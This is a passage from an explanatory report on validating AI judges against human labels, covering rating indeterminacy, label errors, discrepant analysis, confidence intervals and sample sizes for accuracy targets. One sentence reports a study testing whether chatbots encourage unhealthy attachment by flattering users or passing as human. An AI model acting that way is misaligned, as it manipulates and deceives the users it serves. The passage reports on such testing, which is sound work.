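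But individual scores moved a lot. Test-retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their earlier score exactly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their view had changed. With a pass mark of 6, an idea scored near 6 could easily pass one month and fail the next. Early research ideas are unusually hard to assess, so labels on simpler questions are probably steadier.

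The team also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of scores and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in participants' standards. That correction relies on the uncertain 0.44-point rise, so the result is weak evidence that the tuning achieved nothing, but it is a good reason to include some old cases whenever people label new ones.

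### Cases with two defensible labels

Sometimes a single careful labeller could reasonably give the same answer more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). If the rubric for the public-service chatbot only requires an answer to be "correct", a labeller could defend either a pass or a fail for the answer without the deadline.

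Most studies use forced choice, in which the labeller has to pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the labeller marks every label that seems reasonable. Forced choice loses information because different situations can produce the same labels. If 60 percent of labellers choose "fail" and 40 percent choose "pass", the two groups may each be certain, or every labeller may find both labels reasonable and lean slightly towards one.

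Forcing a choice between "pass" and "fail" can also make the wrong judge look best. In an invented example, 80 of 100 replies have one right label and the other 20 could reasonably pass or fail. When in doubt, the labellers and Judge A choose "fail", while Judge B chooses "pass".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 80 clear replies | 5 | 0 |
| Mismatches with the forced label on the 20 open replies | 0 | 20 |
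| Agreement with forced labels | 95% | 80% |
| Verdicts that the labellers would accept as reasonable | 95% | 100% |

Judge A meets a 95 percent target and Judge B misses it badly, although only Judge A has made any real errors.

The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend also accounts for how widely people accept each label. Suppose 90 percent of labellers would accept "fail" for a reply and 60 percent would accept "pass", while the judge accepts "fail" in 80 percent of repeated runs and "pass" in 50 percent. The gap is 0.1 for each label, and the squared gaps add up to 0.02. The judge's score is the average of this sum over all cases, and lower is better.

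The researchers compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each model rated every item ten times. The researchers picked the best judge according to each measure of agreement, then tested how well it filtered content as people would and how well it estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets.

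Problems arise when AI judges and people settle doubtful cases differently. The models also differed widely from one another. When a model had to choose one label for a summary and chose "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models.

The 31 percent is an upper figure, and forced choice did not always lead to the wrong judge. On one task, about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the best kappa was also the best at estimating how common the property was. The researchers also had to simulate the human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various rates at which people would accept a second label, within the range they had estimated for the models. If people accept a second label less often than models do, forced choice would do less damage.

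Response sets require more thought from labellers, but in the experiments, about 100 cases with both kinds of label were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. Where possible, the researchers prefer to remove the doubt at the start by telling labellers how to decide unclear cases or giving them a clearly defined "maybe" option.

### Does matching the majority make a judge accurate?

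Many validation studies rely on the argument that the majority of labellers gives the right answer and the judge matches the majority, so the judge is accurate. This argument depends on four premises.

1. Every case has one right label. The objection is that some cases have two defensible labels, and a vote on those shows only which way the labellers lean. Defenders can reply that a tighter rubric would settle most of them. This is convincing for the missing deadline, where one extra line would do it. It is less convincing for fluency, where a precise rule might be easy to apply but no longer capture what people mean by the word.

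2. The labellers are answering the question that matters. A unanimous vote under a rubric that ignores deadlines shows how this can fail. One reply is that the fault lies in the rubric and has nothing to do with voting. That is true, but it means that part of the label's authority comes from whoever wrote the rubric. Tallam gives the example of labellers who split over whether a customer service bot should offer an immediate refund or try troubleshooting first. That is a business decision, and a majority of contract labellers has no authority to make it.

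3. The majority is more likely to be right than one labeller. If three labellers are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 97 percent of the time. But people with the same misunderstanding can all agree and all be wrong. Organisations can respond by choosing labellers with different backgrounds and mixing in cases with known answers. This makes shared errors easier to find, although on a specialist question one expert may still be right against several laypeople.

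4. A judge that matches the right labels on a sample will also be right on other cases. The objection is that the judge may have matched them without applying the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health-related conversations. The researchers kept each reply the same but reversed the meaning of the rubric, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did so for only 16.8 percent of replies by the model Gemma and 32.2 percent of replies by LLaMA. Another model wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but faulty rubrics are unlikely to account for most of the failures. A possible reply is that accuracy concerns verdicts and not the reasons for them, so a judge can be right for the wrong reasons. That works as long as the cases and the rubric stay the same. If the organisation adds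 the deadline to its rubric, the right labels change, but the judge's verdicts may not.

The argument is strongest when the question is about opinion. If the aim is to predict whether most users would find a reply rude, the majority view is the right answer by definition, and the labellers only need to be representative of the users.

### Cases that cannot be decided

Some cases have no right answer among the usual options because necessary information is missing. The expert in the FutureSearch study annulled three forecasting questions for this reason, and the judge missed two of them. Tallam argues that a chatbot should ask for clarification rather than guess when a user's question lacks context.

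These cases differ from those with two defensible labels. A rule about deadlines settles whether the chatbot's answer passes, but no rule can supply a statistic that a government never published. "Cannot be decided" also should not be a way to avoid a dispute over priorities, such as whether refunds or troubleshooting should come first, because the organisation can resolve that dispute by choosing.

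A judge can meet or miss its accuracy target depending on whether undecidable cases count. In an invented example, two judges each read 1,000 cases, of which 50 are undecidable. Judge C never gives the verdict "cannot be decided", while Judge D sometimes does.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 decidable cases | 931 | 912 |
| Undecidable cases correctly identified | 0 | 40 |
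| Accuracy if undecidable cases are left out | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy if "cannot be decided" counts as a verdict | 93.1% | 95.2% |

Leaving out the undecidable cases makes sense if people will remove them before the judge sees them. It also keeps a few badly written questions from lowering the score of a judge that handles proper questions well. But in most uses, nobody removes them. Judge C would then give 50 firm answers that the evidence cannot support, and they would look just like its other verdicts.

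The main argument against counting "cannot be decided" as a verdict is that it gives both AI judges and human labellers an easy way out of hard cases. If labellers choose it because they are tired or unsure, a judge that also gives up would be scored as correct. A strict definition reduces this risk. The rubric could require labellers to name the missing information and say where they looked for it.

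With such a definition, the target should count "cannot be decided" as a verdict whenever the judge will face undecidable cases in use. Giving that verdict on a decidable case is then an error, just like passing a reply that should fail. As with rare violations, the target also needs a separate minimum for the share of undecidable cases the judge correctly labels.

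## How labelling errors limit the accuracy that can be measured

Even when a case has one right answer, a labeller can misread it, miss a detail or misapply the rubric. A correct verdict then counts as an error, or a wrong verdict counts as a match. A judge that meets a 95 percent target makes at most five errors per hundred cases, and labellers may well make that many.

### How often labellers agree

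If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them is wrong. Disagreement between labellers therefore gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how 14 AI models respond when a user disputes an answer. Llama 3.3 70B, used as the judge, made four separate classifications of each response. It did worst at classifying whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's verdicts.

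*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or passing as human. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. Two people labelled each of 90 replies, and in a follow-up study two people labelled each of 180 new ones.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked whether YouTube videos support the claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cites them for. Two labellers labelled the same 49 claims to test the instructions. Each then labelled a separate set of claims for the comparison with the judges.

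| Study | People with one another | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Alnasser and colleagues, original claim | 69.0%, κ 0.54 (100 responses) | 70.9%, κ 0.52 (320 responses) |
| Alnasser and colleagues, all four questions | 77.5%, κ 0.58 (100 responses) | 82.2%, κ 0.67 (320 responses) |
| Huang and colleagues, first study | 88.9%, κ 0.76 (90 replies) | 86.7%, κ 0.71 (180 comparisons) |
| Huang and colleagues, follow-up | 86.7%, κ 0.73 (180 replies) | 82.2%, κ 0.65 (360 comparisons) |
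| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, GPT-5.2 as judge | 87.8% (49 claims) | 82.4% (102 claims) and 94.1% (101 claims) |
| *SciIntBench*, two judges | κ 0.85 to 0.89 (1,000 replies) | κ 0.86 and 0.87 (nearly all of the same replies) |

GPT-5.2 agreed with one of Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's labellers on 82.4 percent of claims and with the other on 94.1 percent. Each labeller checked different claims, so the gap could come from the claims or the labellers. Two other judges also scored lower against the first labeller, by about 5 and 10 points. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first labeller accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model judging exaggeration more strictly. A team with only the second labeller would have thought GPT-5.2 was close to a 95 percent target.

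Cases that are hard for the judge may be easy for the labellers, even when their agreement figures are similar. On the question about the original claim, Alnasser and colleagues report similar kappas of 0.54 and 0.52, and take this as a sign that the fine distinctions are difficult for everyone. But on the 69 responses where both experts chose the same answer, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches were about how far the model had revised its claim. With just two possible answers, kept or dropped, the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2 percent of the time.

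### The ceiling on measured agreement

Suppose each case has two possible answers, one of them right. Let a be the judge's accuracy and h the share of labels that are right. Suppose also that errors are independent, so a case that misleads the labeller is no more likely than any other to mislead the judge. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

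If 97 percent of the labels are right, a perfect judge scores 97 percent, because every wrong label counts against it. A judge that is 99 percent accurate scores 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or 96.1 percent. A judge that is 95 percent accurate scores 92.3 percent, so it appears to miss a 95 percent target that it meets.

Solving the formula for a gives the judge's accuracy:

a = (measured agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

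The result depends heavily on h. In this invented example, the measured agreement is always 92 percent:

| Share of labels that are right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92.0% |
| 99% | 92.9% |
| 97% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 96.7% |
| 93% | 98.8% |

A team that does not know whether its labels are 95 or 97 percent right cannot tell whether this judge meets a 95 percent target.

One way to estimate h is to have two people label the same cases. If both are right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2 percent of cases. Working backwards from an observed agreement g, and assuming the two are equally accurate:

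h = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

The labellers in Huang and colleagues' first study agreed on 88.9 percent of replies, which implies that about 94.1 percent of their labels were right. A perfect judge would therefore have scored only about 94.1 percent against those labels. The actual judge scored 86.7 percent, which would correspond to a true accuracy of about 91.6 percent. For the follow-up, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 92.8 percent for the labels and 87.6 percent for the judge. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since a question such as whether praise is excessive can have two defensible answers.

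Labelling errors do not explain every low score. On flattery, the labellers agreed with each other on 90 percent of the 20 replies in the follow-up, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched them in only 70 percent of 40 comparisons. Correcting for labelling errors raises its accuracy to about 72 percent, so the judge's own errors would account for nearly all of the shortfall.

The ceiling also matters little when a system is far below it. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, trained a model to detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. An AI labeller, Gemini 3.7 Flash, produced the training and test labels, and one person checked the labels on 197 clips by listening to them. Santhoshkumar estimates that 99.3 percent of labels were right where two other clues in the recording agreed and 93.5 percent where they did not, for a weighted average of 97.1 percent. A model that scored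 much higher than that would be reproducing the labeller's mistakes. The best model scored 86.1 percent, so better labels were not the most urgent need.

### Label errors when violations are rare

The measured true positive rate can be off by much more than the overall share of wrong labels. In an invented example, a judge reads 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are violations. It flags 900 of the violations and 100 harmless posts, so its true positive rate and precision are both 90 percent. The labeller misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless posts as violations. That makes 190 wrong labels, so 98.1 percent of the labels are correct.

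The labeller marks 990 posts as violations, of which 900 are real violations and 90 are harmless. If the judge's errors are independent of the labeller's on both kinds of post, the judge flags 811 of these 990. Its measured true positive rate is then 81.9 percent, and its measured precision is 81.1 percent. Even a perfect judge would flag only 900 of the 990, for a measured true positive rate of 90.9 percent.

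*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this problem that uses the labeller's two error rates separately. Let x be the number of flagged posts that are really violations and y the number that are really harmless. The labeller marked 811 of the flagged posts as violations and 189 as harmless, so:

0.90x + 0.01y = 811

0.10x + 0.99y = 189

Solving gives x = 900 and y = 100, which matches the judge's real performance on the posts it flagged. Applying the same method to the labeller's 990 positives gives the correct count of 1,000 real violations.

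This correction requires a separate estimate of the labeller's error rates, for example from cases with known answers. Other statistical corrections do not correct label errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the human label as the truth and corrects only for the judge's departures from it, so any mistakes by the labellers remain in the result.

### When the judge and the labeller share errors

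All of these corrections assume that human and AI errors are independent, but people and AI models often get the same items wrong. An ambiguous line in the rubric can mislead both, as can a convincing error in a source.

In another invented example, a judge errs on 50 of 1,000 cases and the labeller errs on 30, with both making the same error on 20 cases.

| | Labeller right | Labeller wrong | Total |
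|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Judge wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The judge is 95 percent accurate, but it matches the labeller on 960 cases, or 96 percent. If their errors had been independent, the two would have shared only 1 or 2 mistakes and agreed on 92.3 percent of cases. The correction now makes the estimate worse. With 96 percent agreement and 97 percent label accuracy, the formula gives a judge accuracy of 98.9 percent.

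Accuracy can differ from measured agreement by no more than the share of wrong labels, because only a wrong label can make a correct verdict look wrong or a wrong verdict look correct. This limit holds whether or not the AI and the labellers make the same errors. If 3 percent of labels are wrong and agreement is 96 percent, accuracy is between 93 and 99 percent.

With these labels, a team would need 98 percent agreement to be sure that a judge meets a 95 percent target, and more after allowing for the size of the sample. It could not confirm a 99 percent target, because even perfect agreement would guarantee only 97 percent accuracy. Confirming it would require labels that are at least 99 percent right, unless the team can show that errors are independent.

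### Rechecking only the disagreements

One way to handle doubtful labels is to have an expert recheck the cases where the verdict and the label differ. This takes little work because most cases match. In the example with 1,000 cases, the expert would read only 40.

Suppose the expert makes no mistakes and finds that the judge was right on 10 of the 40 cases and wrong on 30. The team corrects the 10 labels and reports 970 correct verdicts, or 97 percent. The judge's true accuracy is still 95 percent, because nobody rechecked the 20 cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake.

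Rechecking the disagreements can only raise the score, because it can turn mismatches into matches but not the reverse. If the team settled the 40 disagreements by tossing a coin, about 20 would be decided in the judge's favour and the reported figure would rise to 98 percent.

Medical researchers argued about this practice decades ago under the names "discrepant analysis" and "discrepant resolution". In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), Hadgu criticised its use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia. Researchers had compared these new tests with an imperfect older method, then used further tests to settle disagreements. In an editorial, *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), Hadgu endorsed an example by another researcher, McAdam, in which the practice greatly inflated a test's apparent performance.

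The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against the practice in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Its worked example has 220 patients, a new test and an imperfect older test. The two tests agree on 211 patients but are both wrong about 7 of them. The table compares the new test's real performance with the figures before and after rechecking the 9 disagreements, calculated from FDA's counts:

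| | Real performance | Before rechecking | After rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| True positive rate | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| True negative rate | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

Overall agreement was half a point too low before rechecking and about three points too high afterwards, although the recheck contained no errors.

Defenders of the practice argued that it gave a better estimate of the true negative rate than an unreliable older test did. Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* disputes this. In the FDA's example, the defenders would be right about the true negative rate, since the revised estimate of 100 percent is closer to the true 99.4 percent than the original 97.2 percent was. But the estimated true positive rate, already 4.6 points too high, ends up 11.5 points too high. Someone with only the revised figures can't tell which one has improved.

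FDA's remedy is to recheck at least some of the cases where the two methods agree, using a reliable reference for every recheck. In the example with 1,000 cases, the expert could read a random 240 of the 960 matches as well as the 40 mismatches. The expert should find about 5 shared errors among the 240, which suggests 20 among all the matches. Adding the 30 errors already found gives 50, and the estimate returns to 95 percent. However, the expert has to read 280 cases instead of 40, and the sample could easily contain 2 or 8 shared errors by chance instead of 5.

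A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Laboratories still use it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers compared two tests for respiratory viruses and, for four viruses, used a third method to retest only the specimens on which the two tests disagreed. They then scored both tests against the result that two of the three methods gave, so each test helped set the standard for its own score.

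*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* avoids the problem by reporting what an investigation of the disagreements found while keeping the original performance figures. Likewise, a team testing an AI judge can have experts study the disagreements to improve the rubric without changing the score.

### Wrong labels in AI studies

*INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI fact-checker that, using GPT-4o, matched the human label on 72.4 percent of 500 claims, which leaves 138 mismatches. The researchers examined 20 mismatches and found the system clearly at fault in only 6. In more than half of the 20, the human label was at least debatable or the system had given a valid alternative answer.

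One claim labelled "supported" was that Nate McMurray had voted to raise taxes as town supervisor of Grand Island, Nebraska, but he served in Grand Island, New York. Another claim was that *Scientific American* had warned about the safety of 5G. The people who checked it investigated whether 5G was safe, not whether the magazine had issued a warning. Rothermel and colleagues suspect that such errors arose because laypeople did the labelling.

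The review of those 20 cases is good evidence that the dataset contains bad labels, but it cannot establish the system's real accuracy. If the cases were typical, only about 41 of the 138 mismatches would clearly be the system's fault, which would suggest an accuracy of about 92 percent. That estimate would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis, because the researchers report no check of the 362 matches, where some labels are probably wrong too. A fact-checker that also overlooked "Nebraska" would have matched the faulty label, and its error would have gone unnoticed. The researchers were also assessing their own system, and the paper does not explain how they chose the 20 cases.

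Santhoshkumar corrected human labels in a similar way. Seven AI models labelled the same 197 clips as the human listener. On three clips, all seven disagreed with the listener, and a second listen showed that the models were right. Santhoshkumar then recalculated the results with the corrected labels. If the 97.5 percent agreement published for Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of the recalculated results, the model matched 189 of the 197 original labels, or 95.9 percent. The three corrections may all be right, but a clip that both the listener and the models mislabelled would not have been reviewed.

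Santhoshkumar's first set of labels was much worse. It came from a simple rule that treated any pause inside one segment of a transcript as a sign that the speaker had not finished. The listener agreed with only 44.4 percent of these "unfinished" labels. The rule reflected where the transcriber broke the text, which had little to do with whether a sentence was complete. The listener checked a sample from every group of labels, whether or not a model disagreed with them, so the check could expose an error that ran through the whole dataset.

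### Majority votes and statistical models

Collecting three labels per case and taking the majority works very well if errors are independent. If each labeller is right 95 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong on the same case:

share of majority labels that are right = 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3 percent

But suppose a confusing rule leads every labeller to the same wrong answer on 3 percent of cases, and each makes independent mistakes on another 2 percent. Each labeller is still right 95 percent of the time, but their majority vote is right on only 96.9 percent of cases. Adding more labellers cannot raise that above 97 percent.

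Even kappas as high as those between the *SciIntBench* labellers can occur in either situation, so a team needs some cases with known answers to tell which one it is in.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which uses repeated labels to estimate the right answer for each case and each labeller's pattern of errors together. The model can therefore give careful labellers more weight than careless ones, whereas a simple majority vote counts them equally. In its standard form, it also assumes that labellers err independently of one another, given the right answer. The FDA warns that models of this general kind can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results from several models and sets of assumptions.

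### Expert adjudication

Adjudication, in which an expert settles the cases that labellers disagree on, needs fewer labels than a three-way vote. Two labellers who are each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 9.5 percent of cases. If an expert decides all of these correctly, 99.75 percent of the final labels are right. With the confusing rule from the previous example, only about 97 percent are right, because the expert never sees the cases where both labellers give the same wrong answer.

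This kind of adjudication differs from rechecking the judge's mismatches because the judge's verdicts don't affect which cases the expert reads. It can still leave errors in the labels, but it doesn't automatically resolve mismatches in the judge's favour. The FDA recommends that experts who construct a reference standard do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens. For an AI judge, this means settling the labels before comparing them with any verdicts. The expert should also read some cases where the labellers agreed, to look for shared mistakes.

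### Removing doubtful cases

Teams sometimes drop the cases that labellers could not agree on. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the remaining cases are also easier. Suppose a judge is right on 891 of 900 clear cases and 70 of 100 hard ones. Its accuracy is 96.1 percent on all 1,000 cases and 99 percent without the hard ones. Leaving out the hard cases is misleading if the judge will be used on such cases. The FDA similarly warns that leaving out difficult patients produces an overly optimistic picture.

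A set of clear cases is still useful for finding blatant errors. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the judge matched 44.9 percent of the two experts' shared answers, compared with 70.9 percent across all 320 responses, and the lower figure is harder to blame on the labels. But a team that removes cases should report how many it removed and why, along with the judge's results on them.

When a test's result is unclear, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once with every unclear result counted as positive and once with all of them negative. A similar calculation works for doubtful labels. Suppose a team has 1,000 cases and cannot settle the labels for 100 of them. If a judge matches 891 of the 900 clear labels, its accuracy on all 1,000 cases is between 89.1 and 99.1 percent, provided the clear labels are right.

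## How many cases must be labelled

If every reference label is correct, measured agreement differs from the judge's accuracy only because the sample happens to contain easier or harder cases than the rest. For a judge that is 97 percent accurate, samples of 100 cases contain 3 errors on average, but about one sample in 20 will contain none and about one in 12 will contain 6 or more. A larger sample reduces this chance variation, but not the error that wrong labels add.

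### An interval around a score near 100 percent

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of samples. The textbook formula assumes that scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve, the normal distribution:

a ± 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

Here a is the measured accuracy and n is the number of labelled cases. The middle 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

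The formula works well for large samples and middling scores, but it fails near 100 percent because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, and a judge cannot make fewer than zero errors. If the judge makes no errors on 100 cases, 1 − a is zero, so the interval has zero width, as though 100 cases had proved the judge perfect. With 1, 2 or 3 errors, the interval extends above 100 percent.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula in simulations. With 100 cases, the formula's "95 percent" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 100 percent. For a judge that is 97 percent accurate, the intervals contain the true accuracy only about 80 percent of the time. This is because 19 percent of samples have 0 or 1 errors, and the intervals from those samples lie entirely above 97 percent.

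The Wilson interval avoids most of this. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that true accuracy instead of the one for the observed score. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which a result at least as bad would have that chance.

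| Errors in 100 cases | Normal formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 100% | 96.3 to 100% | 96.4 to 100% |
| 1 | 97.0 to 101.0% | 94.6 to 99.8% | 94.6 to 99.97% |
| 4 | 92.2 to 99.8% | 90.2 to 98.4% | 90.1 to 98.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also chooses Wilson for pass/fail samples of 15 to 100 cases. Both papers warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws thousands of new samples from the original one. If the original sample contains no errors, the new samples won't either, so the bootstrap interval also has no width.

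The Wilson interval can still miss the true accuracy more than 5 percent of the time at some accuracies. If a judge is really 99.83 percent accurate, 16 percent of samples of 100 cases give an interval that lies entirely below that figure. This does little harm when the goal is to show that a judge exceeds a target, because these intervals understate the judge's accuracy. An organisation that wants guaranteed coverage of at least 95 percent at every accuracy can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider.

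### What 4 errors in 100 support

The FutureSearch study found 4 errors in 100 verdicts, which gives a Wilson interval of 90.2 to 98.4 percent for accuracy. Bosse and colleagues got the same range from a Bayesian estimate, using a Beta distribution with parameters 97 and 5.

Under the same distribution, the judge's accuracy has about a 98 percent chance of exceeding 90 percent, about a 57 percent chance of exceeding 95 percent, and less than a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding 99 percent. The sample is therefore good evidence that the judge is more than 90 percent accurate and strong evidence that it falls short of 99 percent, but whether it meets the 95 percent target remains very uncertain.

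The uniform prior gives very low accuracies as much weight as high ones, but this has little effect here. If the prior excluded every accuracy below 90 percent, the chance that accuracy exceeds 95 percent would rise only from 57 to 59 percent.

A sample of 100 cases can seldom settle whether a judge meets a 95 percent target. To show with 95 percent confidence that its accuracy is above 95 percent, the judge must make no more than 1 error. At least 10 errors are needed to show that its accuracy is below 95 percent, and anything from 2 to 9 leaves the question open. A judge that is really 97 percent accurate would make 0 or 1 errors in only 19 percent of samples, so a sample of this size would usually fail to show that it is above 95 percent.

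### The sample that a target needs

Showing that a judge meets an accuracy target takes the fewest labelled cases when the judge makes no errors. If its accuracy were exactly 95 percent, the chance of n correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. For a 99 percent target, it takes 299 cases. Dividing 3 by the error rate that the target allows gives approximate values of 60 and 300.

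These figures come from a one-sided test, which allows a 5 percent risk of passing a judge that does not exceed the target. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows only a 2.5 percent risk of this, so it would need 72 cases without an error for the 95 percent target and 368 for the 99 percent target.

A team that expects some errors can allow for them by labelling more cases:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show more than 95% | Cases needed to show more than 99% |
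|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

Four errors would have been few enough to show more than 95 percent accuracy if the FutureSearch sample had held 181 questions. But a team has to choose its row, which sets the sample size and the number of errors allowed, before it starts labelling. If it labels 59 cases, extends the sample to 93 after finding one error, and extends it again to 124 after finding a second, a judge that is exactly 95 percent accurate would pass at one of those three points about 9 percent of the time. That is nearly twice the intended risk of 5 percent.

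The smallest samples also fail many good judges. A judge that is 97 percent accurate gets through 59 cases without an error only 17 percent of the time, and one that is 99.5 percent accurate gets through 299 only 22 percent of the time. A realistic plan therefore also fixes the power, the chance that a judge which really is better than the target will pass. The usual choice is 80 percent. With t for the target and p for the accuracy the team believes the judge has, the normal approximation gives:

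n = ((1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − t))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of passing a judge that only just reaches the target, and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. For a target of 95 percent and a true accuracy of 97 percent, the top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.171 = 0.502. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 630 cases. The bell curve approximation is less of a problem here because the samples are much larger and the result is only a planning figure.

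| Target | True accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | about 2,740 |
| 95% | 97% | about 630 |
| 95% | 98% | about 250 |
| 99% | 99.5% | about 1,990 |

With 630 cases, the judge passes if it makes at most 22 errors, and with 1,990 it passes if it makes at most 12. The sample size depends most on the gap between the target and the judge's true accuracy, since halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Teams that set a target close to what their judge can achieve therefore have to label many more cases than teams whose judge exceeds the target by a comfortable margin.

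The number of cases to label hardly depends on how many verdicts the judge will give, so 630 cases work as well for ten million verdicts as for a hundred thousand. The exception is when the verdicts cover a small, fixed set of cases. If the FutureSearch judge were 96 percent accurate, showing that it beats 95 percent in general would take 2,740 labelled questions, more than the 1,499 in the study. Showing it only for those 1,499 would take about 970, because the labelled questions would make up most of the set.

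All of these sample sizes assume independent cases, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that questions about the same passage of text tend to be easy or hard together. In an invented example, a team labels all 10 claims in each of 63 documents. If errors within a document have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 630 claims give only as much information as 225 independent ones. Labelling one claim from each of 630 documents would avoid this reduction. When that is impossible, the normal formula can be adjusted in a standard way, but Bowyer and colleagues found the adjusted formula unreliable in small samples too. They favour a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own level of difficulty.

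### Sampling by verdict when violations are rare

A sample large enough to measure accuracy may contain very few violations. If 1 percent of posts are violations, 630 random posts include about 6. Even if the judge catches all 6, its true positive rate could be as low as 61 percent. Collecting 59 violations would take about 5,900 random posts.

Nobody knows which posts are violations before labelling them, but everyone can see which ones the judge flagged. A team can therefore draw separate random samples from the flagged posts and the rest. In this invented example, a judge reads 100,000 posts and flags 2,000 of them:

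| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Posts labelled | 300 | 700 |
| Violations among the labelled posts | 240 | 7 |
| Posts that each label stands for | 6.7 | 140 |
| Estimated violations among all posts | 1,600 | 980 |

The raw counts overstate the judge's true positive rate and understate its accuracy. The judge flagged 240 of the 247 violations in the labelled set, a true positive rate of 97 percent. But the team sampled about one in seven of the flagged posts and only one in 140 of the others, so each missed violation in the sample represents about 140 posts, while each caught one represents about seven. After weighting for this, the judge caught an estimated 1,600 of 2,580 violations, or 62 percent, and its accuracy rises from 93.3 percent to 98.6 percent.

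Precision needs no weighting, because it concerns only the flagged posts. It is 240 in 300, or 80 percent. Sampling by verdict helps most with precision, because a simple random sample of 1,000 posts would have included only about 20 flagged ones. A sample drawn by verdict can still be too small. *GANDR* took 37 claims from each class of verdict. If 30 of the 37 verdicts in a class were correct, the Wilson interval would run from 66 to 91 percent.

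The true positive rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only 7 missed violations. The Wilson interval for 7 in 700 is 0.49 to 2.05 percent, which means between 475 and 2,009 missed violations among all posts. The true positive rate could therefore be from about 44 to 77 percent, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged posts. Most further labels should go to posts the judge did not flag, to narrow that range.

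The team should shuffle the two samples together before labelling, so the labellers cannot tell which posts the judge flagged. It should also store each post's weight with its label. If the team later tests another judge on the same posts, the original weights still apply, because they reflect how likely each post was to enter the sample.

### Why tuning cases cannot serve as test cases

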